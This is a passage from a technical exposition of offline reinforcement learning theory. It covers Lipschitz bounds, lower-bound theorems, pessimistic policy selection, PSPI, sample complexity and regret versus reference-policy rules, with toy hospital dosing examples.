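$$\bar f(x) = \min_j\bigl[q_j + \eta\,d(x,x_j)\bigr], \qquad q_i \leftarrow r_i + \gamma \bar f(s_i',\pi)$$

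The first step extends the bounds from the records to every other point, and the second uses these extended bounds to update the bounds at the records. In the first step, the lower bound at $x$ is the maximum of $q_j - \eta\,d(x,x_j)$ over the records $j$. From a suitable starting point, every pass tightens the interval or leaves it unchanged, so an analyst who stops early still has a valid interval. The distance to the final bounds shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of passes.

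Small gaps between records can make the interval wide. Suppose the only record has a reward of 0.5, and the next state-action pair lies 0.1 away from it. With $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the upper bound at the record solves $q = 0.5 + 0.9(q+0.1)$, which gives 5.9. The lower bound is 4.1. The width is 1.8 because the gap of 0.1 recurs at every later step. In general the width is at most $2\eta\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from any state-action pair to its nearest record. This distance shrinks slowly as records are added when states have many features.

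Tang and colleagues compared their lower bound with a 95% bound from importance weighting on Pendulum, a task in which the policy must swing up a pole and keep it upright. Each run lasted 100 steps. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the true policy value, so 1 would mean the bound equals the true value.

| Runs in the log | Importance weighting | Lipschitz method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.009 | −0.131 |
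| 4 | −0.003 | 0.343 |
| 10 | −0.001 | 0.698 |
| 30 | −0.0003 | 0.850 |

The importance bound stays near zero because almost every weight is near zero after 100 steps. The Lipschitz bound is far more useful, but the two are not directly comparable because the Lipschitz bound relies on smoothness and fixed outcomes. In this test, its distance measure and default slope limit came from a neural network fitted to logged data, so its guarantee holds only if that limit was high enough.

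As in the one-step problem, data alone cannot provide a safe limit on the slope of the value function. Tang and colleagues prove that if more than one smooth function fits the records, functions with arbitrarily steep slopes also fit them. An analyst who knows how fast rewards and next states change can calculate a limit for some policies, but only if the discount is small enough to outweigh any tendency of nearby states to drift apart. In a test on an HIV treatment simulator, Tang and colleagues lowered the discount to 0.75 to get a reasonable limit. If a limit is so low that the upper bound falls below the lower bound at some record, their procedure raises the limit by 10% and starts again.

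### When a correct class and good coverage are not enough

Each of these methods needs more than realizability and coverage to produce a short interval. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured in 2019 that this is unavoidable, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Their theorem concerns problems with $S$ states and two actions. The function class contains only two functions, and in each problem the true value function of every policy is one of them. Coverage is also good, since no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the log. Even so, any method with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records will, in at least one of the problems, choose a policy that loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible total reward. With a billion states, that threshold is on the order of a thousand records,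 and with infinitely many states no finite log is enough. Under completeness, the number of records needed would not depend on $S$. The theorem is about choosing a policy, but the construction extends to evaluation, and three steps are enough.

The cause is what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage: the log includes states that no policy can reach. A small example shows how such states can mislead. Suppose a first treatment leaves each patient with one of a million condition codes. A second treatment leads to recovery, failure or transfer to another clinic, and the log has no outcomes from that clinic. The log contains separate records of first and second treatments, and the second-treatment records cover all million codes equally, including codes that the first treatment never produces. Two worlds are possible:

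| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes the first treatment can produce | half | three quarters |
| Outcomes for those codes | 1/2 recover, 1/2 fail | 2/3 recover, 1/3 fail |
| Outcomes for the other codes | 1/2 recover, 1/2 transferred | all transferred |
| Recovery rate after transfer | 0 | 2/3 |
| Value of every code | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In both worlds, half of the second-treatment records end in recovery, a quarter in failure and a quarter in transfer. Without discounting, the policy value is 1/2 in world A and 2/3 in world B. A class of two functions covers both possibilities. No policy leads to a transfer, so the missing clinic data do not count as poor coverage.

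The analyst can tell the worlds apart only if a code appears more than once, for example as the result of a first treatment and at the start of a second. With 100 records of each kind, the chance of any repeat is below 3%. Without a repeat, the two logs look the same, so any interval valid in both worlds must contain both 1/2 and 2/3.

Completeness would solve the problem only by supplying the missing information. In world B, the best predictor of the world A function's targets is 2/3 for the codes the first treatment can produce and 0 for the rest. A complete class would have to contain this function, which identifies the reachable codes. The true density ratio would also identify them, since it is zero for every code the treatment cannot produce.

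Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that come from running a policy and so contain no unreachable states. The number of records required is then at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: roughly $S^{1/3}$, an exponential function of the coverage ratio, and an exponential function of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The construction uses states that the logging policy visits at some steps but that are hard or impossible to reach at others.

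These theorems describe the worst case, which some function classes have enough structure to avoid. If the value function is linear in known features, the Bellman equation becomes a set of linear equations for the weights, and the analyst can estimate their coefficients from the log. Jiang and Xie explain that realizability is enough if these equations have a unique solution, although the estimates become unstable when the equations are close to having several. In the example with values $w$ and $2w$, solving the equations gives the correct answer at $\gamma=0.9$, where fitted evaluation diverges. At $\gamma=5/6$ the coefficient of $w$ is zero, so every $w$ satisfies the equation and the log cannot determine the policy value.

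## Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

The hospital has a lower and an upper bound on the value of every policy, but it still has to choose a policy. Choosing the one with the highest estimated value is unreliable when some policies have few records. Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound instead.

### A guarantee in three lines

Write $\underline V(\pi)$ for the lower bound on the policy value $V(\pi)$, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy with the highest lower bound. If every lower bound is valid, then for any comparison policy $\pi$

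$$\begin{aligned}
V(\hat\pi) &\ge \underline V(\hat\pi) && \text{(the lower bound of } \hat\pi \text{ is valid)}\\
\underline V(\hat\pi) &\ge \underline V(\pi) && \text{(no policy has a higher lower bound)}\\
V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi) &\le V(\pi)-\underline V(\pi) && \text{(combine the two)}
\end{aligned}$$

The loss from using $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi$ is at most the gap between $\pi$'s value and the lower bound on that value. The proof for the pre-trial risk score was a special case in which $\pi$ was the existing rule and the gap was zero, because the log determined that rule's value.

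The lower bounds of all the other candidates must be valid, but they can be arbitrarily far below the true values. By contrast, an analyst who picks the highest estimate needs accurate estimates for every candidate, because overestimating any one of them could lead the analyst to choose it. The log must therefore cover every candidate well, a condition that Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage and that can be impossible to meet. Suppose patients get one of two doses each week for twenty weeks, and a patient's state depends on the whole sequence of doses so far. There are about a million sequences, so at least one of them accounts for no more than a millionth of the records from the final week. Pessimism requires only single-policy coverage, meaning that the log covers one good policy well. If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantee still applies to the best policy that it does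 cover.

In the earlier example with actions worth 1 and 0, the bad action had only one record but had the highest average in about 16% of logs. Chen and colleagues subtract a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(4A/\delta)/n_a}$ from each action's average, where $A$ is the number of actions, $n_a$ is the number of records of action $a$, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 3.2 for the action with one record and 0.1 for an action with 999. The bad action then has the highest lower bound only if its one reward exceeds about 4.1, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 logs.

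They also present a theorem that Rashidinejad and others proved in 2021. If the best action makes up a share $1/C$ of the log on average, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(4A/\delta)}{n}}$$

once $n$ is at least $8C\ln(2/\delta)$. The number of actions matters only through its logarithm, and the analyst doesn't need to know $C$.

All the lower bounds have to be valid at the same time. If each had a 5% chance of being too high, about 50 out of 1,000 would be too high, and choosing the highest bound would tend to select one of them. In problems with several steps, where each policy has its own confidence set, the radius of each set therefore has to include the logarithm of the number of policies.

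### Which dose wins

The table gives the lower bound for each dose under four assumptions. The first row uses the 2,000 records, and the other rows show what the bounds would be with unlimited records of doses 1 and 2.

| Assumption | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.511 | 0.556 | Dose 4 |
| The rate changes by at most 0.15 per unit | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Dose 2 |
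| Curve with one bend | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.00 | Dose 2 |
| The rate never decreases | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |

In the first row, pessimism selects a dose that no patient has received. Dose 4's lower bound is 0.144 below its estimate, compared with 0.04 for dose 2, but its estimate is 0.20 higher, so its lower bound is still the higher of the two. Pessimism penalises an action for the width of its range, so being untried counts against a dose only if it widens that range. A rule that allowed only logged doses would have excluded dose 4 in every row.

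The second row shows the downside this caution can have. If dose 4 actually cures 80% of patients, the hospital loses 0.30 by choosing dose 2. The guarantee does not prevent this, because the gap between dose 4's value and its lower bound would be 0.60. In the last row, doses 2, 3 and 4 tie, although dose 4 must be at least as good as the others. A criterion based on regret would take this into account, but comparing lower bounds alone does not.

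### Penalties at every state

For decisions over several weeks, there are two main ways to build pessimism into the choice of a policy. The first subtracts a margin from the estimated value of every action in every state. Jin, Yang and Wang's pessimistic value iteration does this while working backwards from the last week:

1. Set the value of every state after the last week to zero.
2. For the latest week not yet processed, fit a regression that predicts the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state.
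3. Subtract from each prediction a margin $b(s,a)$ that is large enough to cover the regression's error for that state and action.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and use that result as the state's value. Then move back one week.

If next week's values are too low, this week's targets are too low as well, and subtracting the margin keeps the results below the truth. The values are therefore valid lower bounds in every week. Jiang and Xie show that the loss against any comparison policy $\pi$ is at most

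$$2\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[b_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

The factor of 2 arises because the true value can be one margin above the predicted value, while the lower bound is one margin below it. Only the margins along the comparison policy's path count.

When each state and action has its own records, the margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records. For linear classes, the margin is a multiple of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$, which also determined the width for the dose lines.

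These separate penalties can add up to more pessimism than any single function in the set justifies. Suppose a hospital has tried a new drug only on patients aged about 50, with a standard deviation of one year. Their recovery rate was 0.60 and did not vary with age. The hospital assumes the rate is a linear function of age, and its confidence set has a margin of 0.02 at age 50. Half of its future patients will be 40 and half will be 60. The old drug's recovery rate is 0.50 at every age.

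At age 40, ten standard deviations from the average, the margin is $0.02\sqrt{101}\approx0.20$, so the new drug's lower bound is 0.40. The lower bound is also 0.40 at age 60, so the pointwise rule keeps the old drug for everyone. But any line in the set that is 0.40 at age 40 is about 0.80 at age 60. For every line in the set, the average over the two groups is between 0.58 and 0.62, so giving everyone the new drug is better than giving everyone the old one.

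Li and colleagues explain the difference by showing that, in one-step problems, pointwise penalties are equivalent to searching for the worst case in a larger set, where each state can have its own weight vector. In the example, the pointwise rule uses a rising line for the 40-year-olds and a falling line for the 60-year-olds. This makes the rule more cautious, but its guarantee holds for any mix of patients. If all future patients were 40, the new drug might cure only 40% of them, and keeping the old drug would be the better choice.

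### The worst function in the whole set

The second approach applies pessimism once, to the value of the whole policy at the start of treatment. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F^\pi_\beta}\ V(\pi,f)$$

where $\mathcal F^\pi_\beta$ is the confidence set for policy $\pi$, based on corrected Bellman errors. A single function has to account for all states and all weeks, so low values in one place may require higher ones elsewhere.

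With $N$ functions and $M$ policies, the loss against a comparison policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\ln(NM/\delta)}{n}}$$

As before, $C_\pi$ is the policy's coverage ratio, which is higher when coverage is worse. The three-line proof requires every candidate policy's lower bound to be valid, but only the comparison policy's to be tight. Jiang and Xie's version of the theorem therefore assumes realizability for every candidate policy and Bellman completeness only for the comparison policy.

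If the log comes from running a single policy and that policy is among the candidates, its ratio is 1. The chosen policy therefore cannot be much worse than the policy that produced the log, even if the log covers the other candidates poorly.

The full theorem of Xie and colleagues also applies to comparison policies whose visits the log only partly covers. It divides these visits into a part that the log covers with a ratio of at most a threshold $C$, and a remainder. The first part adds an error of order $\sqrt{C/n}$. The remainder adds an error that depends on how many visits it contains and how much the functions in the set disagree on them.

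For example, suppose the ratio is 4 for 90% of the visits and 10,000 for the rest, and the functions disagree by 1 on the rest. With all other factors set to 1, a threshold of 4 gives an error of about $2/\sqrt n + 0.1$, and a threshold of 10,000 gives $100/\sqrt n$. The lower threshold gives the better bound for logs of up to about a million records. The threshold appears only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the best threshold without the analyst having to choose it, whereas several earlier methods required the analyst to set one in advance. If the functions agree on the visits above the threshold, those visits add no error, so an untried action can still be a safe choice.

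For linear classes with $p$ features, the whole-set bound scales as $\sqrt{p/n}$, and the bound for pessimistic value iteration scales as $\sqrt{p^2/n}$. Both are multiplied by the average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$ along the comparison policy's path. So with 100 features, the whole-set method needs about a hundredth as many records for the same guarantee.

The extra factor comes from the regression targets. In pessimistic value iteration, next week's values contain margins, and the margins depend on a matrix with about $p^2$ entries. The guarantee has to hold for every target that could arise, and there are far more of these than linear functions with $p$ weights. The whole-set method avoids the extra factor because the functions inside its targets are all linear.

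Subtracting a margin can take a function out of the class, so pointwise analyses usually assume that the class contains the best predictor of targets built from any function, whether or not that function is in the class. Jiang and Xie note that for linear classes, this is the same as assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Bellman completeness is weaker because it only considers targets built from functions in the class.

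The improvement by a factor of $p$ applies when the number of actions is small. Xie and colleagues first stated it for policies that always take the action with the highest value, but the proof contained a mistake, and correcting it would have added a factor that depends on the number of actions. They repaired the result with randomised policies that give better actions higher probabilities. Both bounds are upper limits on the loss, so comparing them does not prove that pointwise penalties perform worse by this factor in practice.

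For one-step problems, Li and colleagues tighten the whole-set bound by averaging the features before applying the square root. In the age example, averaging $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$ over the two groups gives about 10, but applying the formula to the average patient gives 1, because that patient is 50.

The analyst can also build the set from models of how patients' states change instead of value functions. The analyst keeps every model that explains the recorded transitions nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy whose lowest value under these models is highest. The same set of models is used for all policies, so the bound does not depend on the number of policies $M$.

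### Balls, cubes and diamonds

For linear classes, the confidence set has so far been an ellipsoid, which becomes a ball after rescaling. Li and colleagues asked whether another shape would lead to better choices in one-step problems. They measure the size of a vector $w$ by

$$\|w\|_k=\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^p|w_j|^k\Bigr)^{1/k}$$

and keep every weight vector $\theta$ with

$$\bigl\|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\bigr\|_k\le\frac{p^{1/k}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(p/\delta)}{n}}$$

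After rescaling, this set is a ball for $k=2$ and a diamond for $k=1$. As $k$ goes to infinity, the norm becomes the maximum norm, the largest absolute value among the coordinates, and the set becomes a cube.

Let $\bar\phi$ be the average feature vector of the best policy $\pi^*$, and let $\hat\pi_k$ be the policy with the highest lower bound for the set of shape $k$. If the noise in each reward is no more spread out than a normal distribution with variance 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

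$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_k)\le p^{1/k}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(p/\delta)}{n}}\;\bigl\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi\bigr\|_{k'},\qquad \frac1k+\frac1{k'}=1$$

The table gives $p^{1/k}$ times the last norm for 100 features. In both columns, the vector $\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi$ has an ordinary length of 1.

| Set | Vector along one axis | Vector spread evenly over all axes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond ($k=1$) | 100 | 10 |
| Ball ($k=2$) | 10 | 10 |
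| Cube ($k=\infty$) | 1 | 10 |

To contain the true weights, the ball's radius must cover the combined error in all 100 coordinates, which is about ten times the error in one. The worst case in the ball can therefore put all of that error in the one coordinate that affects the policy's value. The cube prevents this by limiting the error in each coordinate separately. When the policy's value depends equally on all coordinates, the ball and the cube give the same lower bound.

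Apart from logarithmic factors, the cube's bound is never worse than any other shape's. For each $k$, Li and colleagues also consider the collection of problems in which the norm on the right of the bound stays below a given level, and prove that no method can do much better than $\hat\pi_k$ in the worst case over that collection. The cube achieves the best possible rate on every such collection, whereas each finite $k$ falls short on some. In their simulations with 100 features, the ball did not benefit when the problem depended on a single axis.

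The cube's advantage depends on how the analyst defines the features. Rotating the axes leaves the set of linear functions unchanged, but it can turn a vector along one axis into one spread over all of them. In the table, this raises the cube's bound from 1 to 10. The ball gives the same result for any rotation. Allowing for the best rotation would remove the cube's dependence on the axes, but the result is the ball again.

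When each state-action pair has its own feature, each axis of the cube corresponds to one pair. The cube then gives each pair's average a margin based on that pair's records, and the rule chooses the action with the highest lower bound in each state. This is the tabular version of the pointwise penalty, so separate margins are not always too severe. They were too severe in the age example because the errors for the two age groups were linked.

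### Finding the policy without checking them all

The whole-set rule requires a lower bound for every candidate policy. With two doses and 30 possible states there are already a billion policies that assign one dose to each state, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Xie and colleagues therefore developed a faster algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI):

1. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability.
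2. Find a function that fits the log well and gives the current policy as low a value as possible.
3. In each state, multiply the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta f(s,a)}$, where $f$ is the function from step 2 and $\eta$ is a small step size. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
5. For each new patient, pick one of the $T$ policies at random and follow it for the whole course of treatment.

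In step 2, a penalty replaces the fixed radius, and the algorithm minimises $V(\pi,f)+\lambda\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$, where $\hat{\mathcal E}(f)$ is the corrected Bellman error and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose a new drug came in two versions, each given to half of the patients, but nobody recorded who got which. Overall, 60% recovered. The hospital knows that one version cures 90% of patients and the other 30%, but not which is which. An old drug cures 50%. Each new version has a lower bound of 30%, so the old drug has the highest lower bound of the three. But if the hospital chooses between the new versions by coin toss for each patient, it cures 60% on average, whichever version is better, so this policy has the highest lower bound.

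Suppose we leave out the old drug and run PSPI on the two versions with $\eta=0.5$. At equal probabilities, both possible functions give a value of 0.60. If step 2 returns the function in which version A is the good one, step 3 raises A's probability to 57%. The worst function is then the one in which A is the bad version, so the next update brings A back to 50%. The policies keep alternating between these two. Picking one of them at random for each patient gives A to about 54% of patients and guarantees a cure rate of 0.578. With $\eta=0.1$, the guarantee rises to 0.596.

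The general guarantee starts from an exact formula for the loss in round $t$. Let $\pi_t$ be the current policy and $f_t$ the function found in step 2, and write $\mathrm{BE}_t$ for the Bellman error of $f_t$ under $\pi_t$. Then

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_t)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\bigl[f_t(s,\pi)-f_t(s,\pi_t)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[\mathrm{BE}_t]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_t}}[\mathrm{BE}_t]\Bigr)$$

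The last term is never positive if $f_t$ underestimates the current policy's value, and the middle term is small if the log covers the comparison policy. The first term measures how much better the comparison policy would be if $f_t$ were true. The algorithm can't remove this term in a single round because it must choose $\pi_t$ before finding $f_t$. But the exponential update keeps the term's average over $T$ rounds on the order of $\sqrt{\ln A/T}$ for any sequence of functions.

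PSPI is faster than the exhaustive rule, but its guarantees are weaker. With more rounds, PSPI could produce more distinct policies, and the original analysis has to allow for all of them. With the best number of rounds, about $n^{2/5}$, its error bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$, or like $n^{-1/3}$ for linear classes, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the exhaustive rule. To cut the error bound by a factor of ten, the exhaustive rule needs 100 times as many records, while PSPI needs 1,000 times as many for linear classes and 100,000 times as many in general. PSPI also needs Bellman completeness for every policy it might produce, whereas the exhaustive rule needs it only for the comparison policy.

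*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) removes most of this extra error for a similar algorithm. A policy enters the calculation only through the average values $f(s,\pi)$, so it is enough to limit the complexity of these averages, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Under the usual coverage assumptions, this restores the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

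For linear classes, step 2 is still a convex quadratic problem. The algorithm can store the functions from earlier rounds and compute the policy's probabilities when it needs them, so it doesn't have to list the probabilities for every state. However, computing them requires rescaling over all actions, which is impractical when there are very many.

With neural networks, step 2 requires the nested search that already made intervals hard to compute. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions instead use step-by-step target fitting, which breaks the guarantee. This fitting sets the values of later weeks first, so pessimism about the start of treatment can hardly influence them. Storing a network from every round is also a burden. The algorithm also adjusts the probabilities in each state separately, whereas a neural network policy shares its parameters across states. How to optimise such a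 policy efficiently with the same guarantee is an open problem.

Pessimistic value iteration avoids the nested search, but it needs a reliable margin at every state and action. For neural networks, nobody has a generally valid formula for such a margin.

### How many records are enough

For problems with a finite table of $S$ states, theorists now know the answer up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues show that pessimistic value iteration comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy once the log has on the order of

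$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records, where $C$ measures how well the log covers the best policy. No method can manage with substantially fewer. Many earlier results of this kind held only for logs above some very large minimum size, but this one holds for every level of accuracy.

The result depends on a careful choice of margin. A simple margin uses only the range of possible values and is proportional to $1/\bigl((1-\gamma)\sqrt{n_{s,a}}\bigr)$, where $n_{s,a}$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. A sharper one, up to logarithmic factors, is

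$$\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(s,a)}{n_{s,a}}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,n_{s,a}}$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(s,a)$ is the variance of the next state's value in the records. If all the next states have similar values, this margin is small after only a few records.

With 1,000 states and ten actions, the full table of transition probabilities has ten million entries. For $C=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, the formula gives two million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The analyst can therefore find a good policy from a log too small to estimate the whole table.

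Logs from excellent decision-makers can be even more informative. Rashidinejad and others showed that in one-step problems, the loss can shrink like $S/n$ instead of $\sqrt{S/n}$ if the log contains only the best policy's decisions, where $S$ is the number of states and $n$ is the number of records. With 100 states and 10,000 records, $S/n$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{S/n}$ is 0.1.

For general function classes, the remaining question is how to measure coverage. Nguyen-Tang and Arora propose a measure that includes most earlier ones as special cases. In one-step problems, it consists of an exponent $\rho$ and a constant $C$ such that every function $f$ in the class satisfies

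$$\bigl|\mathbb E_\pi[f^*-f]\bigr|^{2\rho}\le C\;\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\bigl[(f^*-f)^2\bigr]$$

where $f^*$ is the true value function. The left side measures the error in the policy value, and the right side measures the error that the log can reveal. Most earlier measures correspond to $\rho=1$.

Suppose doses range from 0 to 1, and a drug works at every dose above some unknown threshold. The true threshold is 0, so the drug always works. Low doses are rare in the log, where only a fraction $t^4$ of the records are below dose $t$. The target policy spreads its doses evenly from 0 to 1. A function that puts the threshold at $t$ gets the policy value wrong by $t$, but its mean squared error in the log is only $t^4$. With $\rho=1$, no constant $C$ satisfies the condition for all small $t$, so by the earlier measures the log looks useless. With $\rho=2$, the condition holds for $C=1$.

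The log is informative, but precision improves slowly as records are added. With 10,000 records, we expect only one with a dose below 0.1, so the analyst can locate the threshold to within about 0.1. Halving this error takes 16 times as many records.

This matches the general result. When $\rho$ is at least 1 and the log is large enough, the best possible worst-case error for a class of complexity $d$ is on the order of

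$$\left(\frac{C\,d}{n}\right)^{1/(2\rho)}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of actions. For problems with $H$ steps, there is still a gap of a factor of $H$ between the error that Nguyen-Tang and Arora can guarantee and the error they prove unavoidable. They also stress that their conditions are sufficient for learning but may not be necessary, so a log that fails them could still contain enough information to find a good policy.

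## Which worst case to guard against

If the recovery rate changes by at most 0.15 per unit of dose, even unlimited records show only that dose 2 cures 50% of patients and dose 4 cures between 20% and 80%. Pessimism is one rule for turning such a range into a decision, and other rules give different decisions from the same confidence set.

### Four rules, two doses

Let $p$ be the share of patients who get dose 4 and $f(4)$ its unknown recovery rate. The policy value is $0.5 + p\,(f(4)-0.5)$, which lies between $0.5-0.3p$ and $0.5+0.3p$. The pessimistic choice of $p$ maximises the lower end, so everyone gets dose 2, while the optimistic choice maximises the upper end, so everyone gets dose 4.

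Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one available. If dose 4 cures 80%, the best policy gives it to everyone, and the regret is $0.3(1-p)$. If dose 4 cures 20%, the regret is $0.3p$. The larger of these two numbers is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, so minimising the worst-case regret means giving each dose to a random half of the patients.

The last rule maximizes the guaranteed improvement over current practice. If current practice is dose 2, the worst-case improvement is $-0.3p$, so the hospital keeps dose 2.

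| Policy | Lowest value | Highest value | Worst-case regret | Worst-case gain over dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 2 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Dose 4 for everyone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

If the range from $\ell$ to $u$ contains 0.5, the regret rule gives dose 4 to a share $(u-0.5)/(u-\ell)$ of patients. For a range of 0.4 to 0.9, that share is 80%. The rule also breaks the tie that remained under pessimism when the hospital assumed that the recovery rate never decreases. Under that assumption the lower end is 0.5, so the rule gives everyone dose 4 and the regret is zero.

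The even mix is uncomfortable because half of the patients are certain to get the worse dose, and the hospital doesn't know which half. But the hospital will soon find out if it records the results.

### Improving on a reference policy

Pessimism and the comparison with current practice agree here because the log determines the value of dose 2, and subtracting a known 0.50 from every policy's value doesn't change which policy has the highest minimum. The rules can disagree when the log covers current practice poorly. Suppose a second hospital has always given dose 4 but kept no records, so it has only the first hospital's log. Under pessimism, it switches to dose 2. But if dose 4 cures 80% of patients, switching loses 0.30, so a hospital that wants to be sure it does no worse than before keeps dose 4.

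Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for such cases called ARMOR. It builds a confidence set of models of how states change and rewards arise, and chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{M}\ \bigl[V(\pi,M)-V(\pi_{\text{ref}},M)\bigr]$$

where $V(\pi,M)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $M$ is true, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy that the analyst supplies. The reference policy itself scores zero under every model, so, as with the pre-trial risk score, the chosen policy does no worse than the reference if the set contains the true model. Most earlier guarantees of this kind protected only the policy that had produced the log.

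In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells and receives a reward of 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. Under ordinary pessimism, the agent goes left for the known 0.1. But under some models in the set, the right end has a high reward, and the agent must go right to do as well as the reference.

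A radius that is too large makes fewer improvements provable, but it can't remove this protection. Under ordinary pessimism, by contrast, a larger radius can lower the bound on a good existing policy until another policy replaces it. ARMOR can also compete with the best policy in the log, but only with a well-chosen radius and a log that covers the reference policy too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the protection on 14 data sets of simulated robot control, using a reference policy that imitated an expert and took actions outside the log. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five data sets and no worse on the other nine, where "no worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which could hide a small loss. The practical version uses neural networks to search for the worst model, and the guarantee fails if that search is too weak. When the learner started from a policy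 trained to imitate the reference in the logged situations, it performed far worse than the reference on some tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the method cannot improve on a reference policy that is optimal under at least one model in the set, since no alternative can beat it under that model. Doses 2 and 4 are both such policies, so the two hospitals, which use them as references, keep different doses on the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake. The method also keeps a bad practice if one far-fetched model in the set makes it optimal.

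### Is pessimism the best use of a fixed log?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared pessimism with its alternatives in one-step problems where each action has its own records. They considered every rule that picks the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of action $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of records. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, a positive one gives optimism, and zero gives the plain average. As long as $\alpha$ stays within the usual confidence margin, the worst-case regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(kn)/n_{\min}}$, where $k$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the total number of records and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest $n_i$. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. By this standard, pessimism is no better than optimism.

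The earlier example with two actions worth 1 and 0 shows why. One action has 999 records and the other has one. Each rule's chance of choosing the wrong action depends on whether the better or the worse action has the single record.

| Rule | Bad action has one record | Good action has one record |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | 0.00002 | 0.98 |
| Highest average | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Highest upper bound | 0.98 | 0.00002 |

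Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result in every problem. They take two mirror-image problems, one where the first action is better and one where the second is. A rule that favours the first action almost never fails when that action is better. A neutral rule balances the two errors as well as possible, but in each problem it fails many times as often as the rule that favours the better action. This ratio grows without limit as records accumulate.

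They still give two reasons to prefer pessimism. The first is that logs on which optimism does better are rare. Optimism needs a log that covers all the bad actions, while pessimism needs only one good action with many records. Suppose a log has many records for five of ten actions, chosen at random, and one record for each of the others. Optimism has the better guarantee only if those five are exactly the five worst, which is one case in 252. In simulations, pessimism became the best rule in almost all cases as the number of actions grew. Real logs are not random. Doctors, for example, presumably choose good treatments more often than bad ones, which helps pessimism further.

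The other reason comes from a different measure. Xiao and colleagues divide the regret by the error we would make in estimating the best action's value if we knew which action it was. For pessimism, this ratio is never more than about $\sqrt{\ln n}$. For optimism and the plain average, it can grow faster than that without limit. Dividing by this error discounts losses when the log covers the best action poorly, so the measure appeals mainly to people who already accept that such losses are unavoidable.

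Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the comparison measures rules by a goal they weren't designed for. The pessimistic rule maximises the worst-case value, while Xiao and colleagues score it by regret. When a learner can experiment, the two goals lead to the same policy, because experiments eventually resolve the uncertainty. With a fixed log, some uncertainty remains, and the goals can lead to different policies. Each rule is optimal for its own goal by definition, so arguing that one rule is better can't decide between the goals.

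The choice therefore depends on what the hospital most wants to avoid. If dose 4 might kill patients, the worst-case value matters more than a missed improvement. If a missed cure is as bad as a harm of the same size, regret is the better measure. A reference policy makes sense when experience outside the log supports current practice. Optimism is hard to justify for a final decision, but it becomes attractive when the hospital can observe the results and change its policy.

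### The worst model's best policy

Two methods can both call themselves pessimistic and still choose differently. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, distinguish them by the order of two steps. Policy-centric pessimism finds each policy's value under its worst model and picks the policy for which this is highest:

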